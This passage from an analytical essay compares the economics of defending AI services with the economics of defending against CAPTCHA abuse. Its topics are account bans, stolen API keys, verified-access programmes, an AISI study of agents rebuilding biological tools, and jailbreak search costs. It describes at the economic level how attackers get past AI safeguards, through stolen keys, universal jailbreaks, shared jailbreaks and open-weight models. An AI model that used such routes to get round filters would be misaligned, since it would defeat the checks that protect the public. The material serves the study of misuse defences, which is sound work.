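Anthropic also compared network addresses, and other companies confirmed some of the findings from their own services. Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with all three companies it named. It published the size of each campaign but not how long each one ran. It caught MiniMax's campaign still under way, and saw the company move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

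Banning one account at a time did little to stop these campaigns. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that kept large stocks of accounts and replaced each one they lost. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. To stop such an operation, a developer has to find most of its accounts at the same time.

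Anthropic responded with tools for detecting coordinated activity. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited those account types most. Developers offer such accounts to people with good reasons for access and little money, who must now provide more evidence that they qualify.

### Review and bans

Investigators who review an account later can use evidence that a filter never had. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that cases start from its detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners or public information. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user was. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve safeguards. In one case they connected an account holder's methods and targets with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage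 group.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis included only cases with enough detail to study, so the total number of bans was higher. The figure shows that bans are routine, but it can't show how many attackers Anthropic missed or how many honest users it banned by mistake.

A ban also comes too late for the first victims, even if a reviewer closes the account the next morning. The September report describes criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. In one breach they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

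According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic banned the accounts in every case it described. Only one case, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Stronger safeguards probably helped, but Fable 5 came out only in June, so attackers had much less time to misuse it than the older models.

### Stolen keys and resold access

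Account checks assume that the person using an account is the one who built up its history. Thieves get around this assumption by stealing API keys, the strings that identify a paying customer's software to the AI service. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell the key or use the service while the owner pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the owner's name.

ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign against European parties and media entirely on stolen keys, and took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions. A third group stole several companies' keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI firms in four days. It wanted an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. In these cases the thieves took the keys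 from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic itself. The customers had often left them exposed in public code or apps.

A developer may notice a sudden change in how a key is used. The key's owner is often better placed to notice, because it knows which requests it sent and receives the bill. Keeping attackers from using legitimate accounts therefore depends partly on thousands of customers whose security the developer doesn't control.

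Stolen access is resold, and the people who buy it are also at risk. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Buyers of AI access can't easily tell which model they are using, whereas buyers of CAPTCHA answers learn within seconds whether the answers work. This makes it easier for sellers to defraud AI customers and may put off some buyers.

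Payment checks help link accounts and make each new one cost money, but they don't stop someone from using a stolen key, because its owner has already paid. Identity checks tie an account to a person, but criminals are trying to defeat those too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its models to run services that supply synthetic identities. The 2026 report describes a group that stockpiled verified accounts at financial exchanges and online marketplaces. Those companies' checks may differ from an AI developer's, but the case shows that a verified account doesn't guarantee a genuine customer.

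### Verified access for security work

Verified access loosens the filters for people who first show evidence that they can be trusted, whereas most account checks are meant to find grounds for suspicion. OpenAI bases Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, on the idea that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). The ordinary filters block most cybersecurity requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, and Daybreak removes many of those filters for approved users.

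The table shows the main programmes as they stood in autumn 2026.

| Programme | Who can apply | What OpenAI checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Identity, account security and intended use | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations doing more sensitive work, such as test attacks | Stronger verification and closer control | Fewer refusals from Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
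| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose and internal controls | Main OpenAI models for approved life-science work |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations and US university labs | The institution and its research plans | Models built for life-science research |

According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, an individual needs a paid plan and has to pass a government ID check and further identity screening. Since October, individuals have also needed a physical security key, a small device that holds a login secret nobody can copy off it. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager as a substitute, but users can keep one as a second way to sign in, so they don't need the device for every login.

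These rules cover how a person signs in, but they don't protect an API key that an approved organisation has left in its code. For its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore also requires the organisation to register the network addresses it will connect from, so a stolen key shouldn't work from any other address.

Approved users still face some filters, and OpenAI restricts them to systems that they own or have permission to test. Blue users get no reduction in refusals from Astra, the most capable of these models. In May 2026, CyberScoop described Daybreak as a more open alternative to Mythos, which Anthropic restricts more tightly.

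OpenAI originally barred approved users from passing their access on to customers. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) set out an exception for partners such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which can use the models in services they sell, though their customers never get direct access. The arrangement reaches many more defenders, but OpenAI relies on each partner to know whose systems that partner is testing. The company says safeguards "can include" identity checks, logging and human oversight, depending on the work.

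By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). This is good evidence that verified access can operate at a fairly large scale. The announcement gives no figures for rejected applications, suspended users or misuse, so it does not show how well verified access keeps attackers out.

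### Verified access for biology

In biology, OpenAI puts more weight on the institution than on the individual. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission and a named person who watches for insider threats. The institution must also review its staff's access periodically, carry out background checks where appropriate, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

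These terms address a weakness of any identity check: a real scientist with a real job can still have bad intentions. An employer can see things that an AI developer can't, such as what the scientist orders and does in the laboratory. But the employer may not look carefully, and OpenAI relies largely on the employer's word that it does.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. Discovery covers everyday tasks such as analysing data and planning experiments. Research covers frontier work, includes a newer model and requires a separate, harder review. Organisations that pass this review get lighter monitoring than Discovery users.

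### Objections from researchers and OpenAI's replies

Many biologists consider the ordinary filters too strict. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that a refuse-first approach disrupts legitimate work, and quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, whose "daily experience is one of frustration". OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and it offers less restricted models to selected institutions that have service agreements with it.

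That is a reasonable answer for a large laboratory, but not for a student, an independent researcher or a small institute abroad. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that GPT-Rosalind was at first open only to business customers in the United States. The later academic route is for US universities, and Daybreak isn't available in every region either. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that developers restrict access to riskier tools more strictly while balancing security against equitable access.

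Rejected applicants have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. Explanations would help fraudsters, but without them an honest applicant can't correct a mistake. When OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue users, apologised and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

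Verification also reduces privacy. Applicants have to share extended personal information, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, and OpenAI replies that this protects powerful tools from misuse. People who decline can still use ChatGPT with the standard filters, but security researchers whose daily work triggers those filters can't easily decline. These researchers also handle their clients' secrets, and Daybreak approval doesn't by itself stop OpenAI from keeping a record of their requests.

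Other critics think the companies have too much discretion. Céline Gounder, a physician, commented on five cases in the September report in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that Anthropic had blocked the scientists voluntarily and that no legal guardrails existed. A less careful company could have let them continue.

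### Rebuilding a tool instead of applying for it

Limiting a biological tool to verified users protects it only if outsiders can't easily make their own copy. On 26 October 2026 AISI published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of whether AI coding agents could make such copies. The study covers three specialised tools: an unnamed closed tool for designing molecules; ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein sequence to fit a given shape; and RFdiffusion3, the most complex, which generates new protein structures.

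Each agent had 12 hours on one mid-range graphics processor, without internet access. It received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The researchers compared the agent's copy with the original on one measure. The table shows each agent's best result from three attempts with the full paper, as a percentage of the original's score.

| Agent | Closed molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
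|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.4% | 112.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 94.1% | 105.3% (looked up known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 100.2% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.1% | 82.4% | 54.7% |
| Average cost per attempt | $12.73 | $19.22 | $31.24 |

No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol matched its score by returning protein structures already in a public database. Almost all the structures from Opus 5's best copy lacked a common building block of natural proteins. But when the researchers ran RFdiffusion3's own published training code for 12 hours, it scored zero. The time limit may therefore have been the obstacle, and an agent with more computing power might do better.

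There are also reasons to be cautious about the successes. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, and the researchers found signs in 17 of 24 attempts that the agents remembered details of it. They found few such signs for the closed tool, which makes it the better test of managed access. However, they scored copies of the closed tool mainly on whether the molecules were chemically valid. Chemical validity doesn't show whether a molecule would do anything useful, so a copy that matches the tool on this score may still be a poor substitute for it.

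Hiding the details of a method gave little protection. The agents averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper. On the closed tool, the paper made almost no difference. But all the agents received suitable training data, which somebody copying a tool in secret would have to find. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore suggest looking at controls on data. In a companion study, AISI found that leaving dangerous data out of the training of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but further training could undo it.

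The study also shows how one safeguard depends on another. The researchers tried to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. A developer that hosts a coding agent can refuse such work or ban the account behind it, but Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are open-weight models that people can run without an account. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes refusals and data filtering as less robust than some other measures against coding agents, but still recommends that developers use both as part of a layered defence.

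### How close the parallel with websites is

A stolen API key works much like the established Google account that got AI agents past reCAPTCHA v3, because in both cases the attacker uses a reputation that somebody else earned. Under both reCAPTCHA v3 and AI services that judge accounts, honest people who have no history or prefer not to identify themselves get worse service.

An AI developer has more evidence than a website, however, because it can read what the borrower asks for. If someone uses a retailer's key to probe other companies' networks, that looks suspicious however good the key's record is. Reading requests also means that account monitoring at an AI company can intrude further into people's lives than a website's risk score.

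Payment also helps defenders, because many of the accounts worth stealing are paid and leave billing records that can connect them. Someone banned by one website can usually find thousands of others, but only a few companies offer the most capable models, and they already share technical evidence about attackers. A mistaken ban also does more harm to an honest user, because there are few equivalent services.

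If the pessimistic prediction is right, developers should increasingly reserve dangerous capabilities for people they have checked. The growth of verified access fits this, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI presents these programmes mainly as a way to spare legitimate users from strict filters, and it keeps some filters on after approval. A developer could want to spare those users even if its filters stopped every attacker.

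Account monitoring helps more against attackers who need more from the model. Copying a model takes millions of exchanges, and a hacking campaign can last for weeks, so both leave long records. Someone who opens a new account and needs only a few dangerous answers leaves almost no record. Verified access withholds those answers until the developer knows who is asking, but this works only if the filter stops ordinary accounts from getting them.

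## What attack and defence cost

A defence that attackers can get past may still be worth having if getting past it costs them more than they gain. Motoyama and colleagues judged CAPTCHAs this way, and the same reasoning works for input filters. For either defence, an attack pays when

*V* > *F*/*N* + *c*/*p* + *L*

where

- *V* is what one success would earn the attacker if nothing went wrong afterwards
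- *F* is the one-off cost of a method, such as writing a solver or finding a jailbreak
- *N* is the number of successes the method gives before it stops working
- *c* is the cost of each try
- *p* is the chance that a try succeeds, so a success takes 1/*p* tries on average
- *L* is the expected loss to later defences, such as the closing of an account.

The cost of passing the gate is *F*/*N* + *c*/*p*. A defender can raise this cost by repairing weaknesses sooner, which lowers *N*, or by making each try less likely to succeed, which lowers *p*. Monitoring accounts raises *L*.

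### Spam and the price of an answer

An attacker who hires people to solve CAPTCHAs pays nothing upfront, and in 2010 the price was as low as $0.001 per answer. Motoyama and colleagues combined that price with an estimate that each spam message advertising medicines earned about $0.00001. At those rates, a spammer would recover the cost of the CAPTCHA for a new email account after sending about 100 messages.

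How long the account lasts depends on later defences. Suppose it could send 1,000 messages and earn one cent. If the email provider closes it after 100, the spammer earns only 0.1 cents, which just covers the CAPTCHA. At 0.01 cents per answer, the lowest price in 2026, the provider would have to close the account after 10 messages to hold the spammer to break-even. Cheaper answers therefore force websites to rely more on their other defences, which cost more and bother customers more. Motoyama and colleagues advised using only the CAPTCHA until the attacker breaks even, and adding the expensive checks at that point.

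Google seemed to be doing something similar in 2010. It asked some people to confirm a phone number, but only after they had passed a CAPTCHA and done something suspicious, such as opening several accounts from one internet address. Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market, but then became hard to buy at any price. This evidence is anecdotal, but CAPTCHA answers had made up only about an eighth of the old price, so the phone check was probably the main reason accounts became hard to buy.

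The 100-message figure is rough because the revenue estimate comes from a single study of spam that didn't go through webmail accounts. Sending spam through webmail could cost customers over 100 times as much. If each message also earned 100 times as much, one message would cover the cost of the CAPTCHA.

### Software against hired labour

With traditional solving software, nearly all the cost comes at the start. If a hired answer costs *w* and the software costs *s* to run per correct answer, the software pays for itself after

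*F* / (*w* − *s*)

correct answers. With labour at $0.0005 per answer, the $10,000 solver that Motoyama and colleagues imagined has to give 20 million correct answers, which takes about 67 million tries. They also found a developer who was selling a reCAPTCHA solver for $6,500 and was free to sell it to others too. At the same wage, a solving service would have needed 13 million correct answers to recover that price.

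The spamming program Xrumer cost only $540 because many customers shared the cost of developing it. A spammer who would otherwise have paid $1 per thousand CAPTCHA answers would recover the price after 540,000 CAPTCHAs, and would also get a tool for posting the spam. The saving applied only to the weaker CAPTCHAs that Xrumer could solve.

General AI models reversed this pattern, since they need little preparation but cost money on every try. Sivakorn and Gottlieb put the cost of Halligan, the 2025 solver, at $0.024 per challenge, while Salman and Bicakci give the same rate as $2.40 per 100 solutions. "Solutions" could mean only correct answers, but Teoh and colleagues, who built Halligan, also use the word for wrong ones, and describe 280 of its 1,023 failures as solutions that were nearly correct. The figure is therefore most likely the cost of a try. Halligan solved 1,577 of 2,600 challenges,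 so a success cost $0.024/0.607, or about $0.04.

*COGNITION* runs into a related problem when a website limits the number of tries. With a limit of *k*, a solver makes on average

(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / *p*

tries, and the paper multiplies this by the price of a try to estimate the cost of a successful solve. But some solvers reach the limit without succeeding. Take a puzzle that a model solves 10% of the time, at one cent per try, with a limit of three. The average is 2.71 tries, or 2.7 cents, but only 27.1% of these sessions end in success. Each success therefore costs ten cents, which is simply *c*/*p*. The paper's formula makes hard puzzles look cheaper to break than they are.

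The table compares several methods by cost per success, assuming that attackers also pay for failed attempts. It includes the 2010 estimate of what a spam message earns only to give a sense of scale.

| Method | Cost per try | Success rate | Cost per success | Messages to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired worker, 2010 | $0.001 | treated as 100% | $0.001 | 100 |
| Solving services on reCAPTCHA v2, 2026 | $0.0001–$0.005 | 100% | $0.0001–$0.005 | 10–500 |
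| Best service on reCAPTCHA v3, 2026 | up to $0.003 | 63% | up to $0.0048 | up to 480 |
| Halligan, 2025 | $0.024 | 60.7% | $0.04 | 4,000 |
| AI assistant, nine pictures, 2026 | $0.15 | 95.5% | $0.16 | 16,000 |
| AI assistant, sixteen squares, 2026 | $0.27 | 50.5% | $0.53 | 53,000 |

The prices and success rates for the solving services come from Ousat and colleagues, and those for the AI assistant come from Sivakorn and Gottlieb. The services did very badly on reCAPTCHA v3, but the best one could still supply a good score for less than half a cent if the website let the attacker try again.

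At four cents per answer, Halligan always costs more than hired labour, but solvers like it have been getting cheaper. An earlier one, *Oedipus* (2024), cost 13.1 cents per answer with GPT-4 and 3.1 cents with Google's Gemini, on puzzles that require some reasoning.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb describe their solver, which runs on free models, as having zero cost, but it still needs a computer. It took about 104 seconds per successful session, including time spent on failed ones, so a laptop running one session at a time could complete about 830 successful sessions a day. If the laptop costs $600 and lasts two years, each success costs about a tenth of a cent, the same as paying a person to solve a CAPTCHA in 2010. The models need less than a second per challenge, so the laptop could probably run several sessions at once, which would lower the cost further. But solving services are already so cheap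 that a small attacker would save little by switching.

Harder puzzles also raise attackers' costs less than the drop in AI success rates suggests. *COGNITION* redesigned a puzzle about picking out an animal, and leading models' success rate fell from more than 95% to zero. An attacker can't use those models on the new puzzle but can still hire a person to solve it. The cheapest method that works sets the attacker's cost, so making a puzzle impossible for AI raises that cost only to the price of human labour.

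Many attackers evidently find these prices worth paying. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 groups that try stolen passwords on many websites, in which 65% of attacks used solving services and rented home internet connections. They also cite an estimate that the solving market is worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year.

### What a jailbreak costs per use

Most of the cost of a jailbreak is in finding it. The universal jailbreaks that testers reported to Cunningham and colleagues took an average of 27 hours to find against Anthropic's older filters and 100 hours against the exchange classifier. The table converts those hours into a cost per use, based on an invented expert wage of $100 an hour and invented numbers of uses.

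| Uses before the fix | 27-hour search | 100-hour search | 100-hour search, half the capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,700 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 | $270 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 100 | $27 | $100 | $200 |
| 1,000 | $2.70 | $10 | $20 |

The last column adjusts for jailbreaks that make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured two such jailbreaks. The more damaging one removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, which would raise the cost of a $100 use to about $670. This assumes that an answer half as good is worth half as much, which may understate the attacker's cost, because one serious mistake can ruin a long project.

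Even spread over 1,000 uses, the 27-hour jailbreak costs about $2.70 per use, which would have bought 2,700 CAPTCHA answers in 2010. A filter can therefore make small-scale misuse unprofitable much more easily than a CAPTCHA can. For example, a scammer who would earn 50 cents from each of the model's answers has no reason to pay $2.70 for one.

Like Halligan's price, these search costs count only the people who succeeded. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system and found one serious weakness, which took its finder 30 hours. At $100 an hour, the successful search cost $3,000, but all the searching together cost about $174,000. An attacker with the average tester's skill, who doesn't know in advance whether they will succeed, should expect a cost closer to $174,000. An expert may need far less. AISI's team took about seven hours to break another company's biology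 safeguards, which would cost about $700 at the same wage.

Account bans could add a lot to these costs. The testers, who had Anthropic's permission, needed about 113,000 queries for each serious weakness they found in the exchange classifier. If a developer closed an outside attacker's account after every 100 queries and each new account cost $20, the attacker would need 1,130 accounts. These would cost $22,600, more than twice the cost of 100 hours of expert time. Stolen accounts might cost less, and a careful attacker could test ideas on another model first.

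Sharing a jailbreak can make each use much cheaper, depending on what leads the developer to fix it. Suppose that finding the jailbreak cost $10,000 and the developer always repairs the filter after seven days. One attacker who makes 20 requests a day gets 140 uses, at about $71 each. A hundred buyers who each do the same get 14,000 uses between them, at about 71 cents each.

Now suppose that the developer has a 1% chance of noticing each use and repairs the filter immediately. It will notice after 100 uses on average, however many people share the jailbreak. Sharing therefore divides the total cost among more people but leaves it at about $100 per use. In practice repairs take time, so sharing probably lowers the cost per use somewhat. But the better a developer is at noticing jailbreaks, the less a seller can gain from finding more customers.

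### Bounties and safety cases

Bounties give a rough idea of the price of a jailbreak. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its early filters, and nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours. In a public challenge in February 2025, it paid $55,000 to four winners, one of whom had found a universal jailbreak. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards on ChatGPT agent. FAR.AI's estimate of more than $14,000 for the best-protected models in 2026 is in the same range.

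These figures are weaker evidence than their agreement suggests, because companies choose the size of their own bounties. An unclaimed bounty may also mean the pay is too low. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of finding a $15,000 jailbreak in 100 hours would earn $15 an hour on average, and people with the right skills can usually earn more elsewhere. A criminal buyer might offer more than the developer.

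*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how developers can also estimate how much their safeguards delay an attacker. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer has testers measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then enters the result into a model that estimates how much this effort would discourage people from misusing the AI.

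In such a model, faster repairs delay the attacker more. Suppose a project needs 50 dangerous answers, each search for a jailbreak takes 100 hours, and the developer fixes each jailbreak after 20 uses. The attacker then needs three jailbreaks, which take 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks, to find. If the developer took so long that one jailbreak could supply all 50 answers, the delay would be only 100 hours.

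Testers can measure how many hours an attack takes, but not how many people would attempt one or how soon they would give up. A safety case based on the effort an attack requires has to rely on expert judgement for those numbers, and its conclusion may depend on them more than on the red-teaming.

### When one success is enough

A CAPTCHA only has to make mass abuse unprofitable. Suppose a spammer opens a million accounts and makes a profit of $5,000. Raising the cost of each account by one cent adds $10,000 and turns that profit into a $5,000 loss. Someone who wants to build a weapon might pay the same $10,000 for a single jailbreak and then have what they need.

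For the second attacker, *V* isn't really an amount of money, so making the attack harder stops them only if they run out of money, skill or patience. A filter therefore helps mainly by reducing the number of people who can get past it. If 1,000 people would misuse a model and only ten of them could manage a 100-hour expert search, the filter stops 99% of them. That would be an excellent result against spam, but its value against biological weapons depends on what the other ten could do with the answers.

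The risk of getting caught may matter more to such an attacker than the cost of the search. A spammer who loses an account can open another, but someone planning a mass attack could go to prison if the developer reports them. *L* could therefore be very large, if the developer notices the attempts and can identify who made them.

### The open-weight alternative

An attacker who can't get past a filter can instead use an open-weight model, which has no such filter. A spammer who needs Gmail's reputation has no equivalent choice, because an account on another website doesn't carry that reputation. A filter can therefore deny an attacker at most the difference in capability between the guarded model and the best open-weight model the attacker can run.

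That difference can be smaller than it looks, because a jailbreak may make the guarded model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored only 49% and 32.3% on the GPQA Diamond science test under the two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tested. DeepSeek had reported 71.5% for its open-weight model R1 that January. For questions like these, an attacker would have done better with the free model than with either jailbreak. The two companies may have run the test differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Multiple-choice science questions are still a poor measure of how well a model could help build a weapon.

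Running a large open-weight model costs money too. If a suitable server costs $20 an hour to rent, the $10,000 for a 100-hour jailbreak search would rent it for 500 hours. The attacker would also avoid the risk that an AI developer reads the requests.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged behind the leading models by about three months on average. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months that December. Both estimates are about a year old and concern general ability, so the current gap in a dangerous skill could be larger or smaller.

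AISI's October 2026 study of coding agents provides newer but narrower evidence. The open-weight model Kimi K3 roughly matched the closed models at rebuilding the two simpler biological tools but scored zero on the hardest tool, which no agent clearly rebuilt. Open-weight models may therefore be good enough for many tasks but still fall short on the hardest ones.

If open-weight models are six months behind filtered ones, a filter can keep a new ability out of general reach for about six months. How much this helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. Software companies can fix many security flaws in six months, but developing a vaccine and giving it to enough people usually takes longer. Each new model also brings new abilities, so the filter keeps restricting access to the latest ones even as open-weight models catch up with the old ones. If open-weight models ever caught up completely,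 a filter would mainly stop people who don't know how to use them or can't afford to run them.

### What false alarms cost the developer

Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so it would block 5,000 in 10 million. If ten of those come from people who pose a real threat, one block in 500 is justified and the other 4,990 are false positives. If those ten are also the only threats in the 10 million, one exchange in a million is dangerous, and a blocked exchange is 2,000 times as likely to be dangerous as an average one. The filter is therefore useful for choosing which exchanges to examine more closely, but a block is weak grounds for banning the sender.

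Reviewing the blocked exchanges costs more than running the filter. If each review takes ten minutes and a reviewer costs the company $60 an hour, reviewing all 5,000 blocks costs $50,000, or $5,000 for each real threat. If answering each exchange costs one cent, answering all 10 million costs $100,000, and a filter that adds about 1% to the computing costs adds $1,000. The 2025 version, which added 23.7%, would have cost $23,700. A developer could now save more by reducing false alarms than by reducing the filter's computing further.

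If each false alarm wastes five minutes, the 4,990 blocked users also lose about 416 hours, worth about $7,500 at $18 an hour. Adding the computing and the reviews brings the filter's total cost to about $58,500. The filter is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage by more than about one in 1.7 million over those 10 million exchanges. This estimate leaves out abandoned research and lost customers, but the filter would still be worth having if those costs were many times larger than the ones counted here.

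### The time that CAPTCHAs take from users

A CAPTCHA inconveniences each user much less than a false alarm does, but it affects many more users. In *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, Bursztein and colleagues (2010) found that visual CAPTCHAs took an average of 9.8 seconds to solve, while audio ones, which blind visitors may have to use, took 28.4 seconds. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) found that photo grids take 15 to 26 seconds and that solving time rises by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old.

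At $18 an hour, a 20-second puzzle takes ten cents' worth of an honest visitor's time. An attacker who uses a solving service pays at most half a cent, which is no more than a twentieth as much. Searles and colleagues cite a count of 15.2 million websites that use CAPTCHAs. If each site's visitors together solved an average of 85 such puzzles a year, their lost time would be worth more than the highest estimate of the solving industry's annual revenue.

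Websites lose customers too. In the same study, between 18% and 45% of participants gave up after seeing the first CAPTCHA, depending on the pay and the task. People who thought they were testing a sign-up form were more than twice as likely to leave as those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs. Paid participants can easily move on to another job, so these rates probably overstate how many real customers would leave. But losing even a small share of customers is expensive. If one shopper in 100 leaves and would have brought in $10 of profit, the shop loses an average of ten cents per visitor.

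A 20-second CAPTCHA takes 10 million visitors about 55,600 hours in total, more than 130 times what users would lose to the filter's false alarms over 10 million exchanges. A stricter filter loses most of this advantage. Fable 5's filters affected just under 5% of sessions at launch. If each of those interruptions also took five minutes, users would lose nearly 42,000 hours over 10 million sessions, three-quarters as much as with the CAPTCHA. Many would lose less, because a weaker model could often answer instead. Filters also spread the burden much less evenly than CAPTCHAs, which delay almost everyone by a few seconds. Most people lose no time to a filter, but a toxicologist can lose hours of work.
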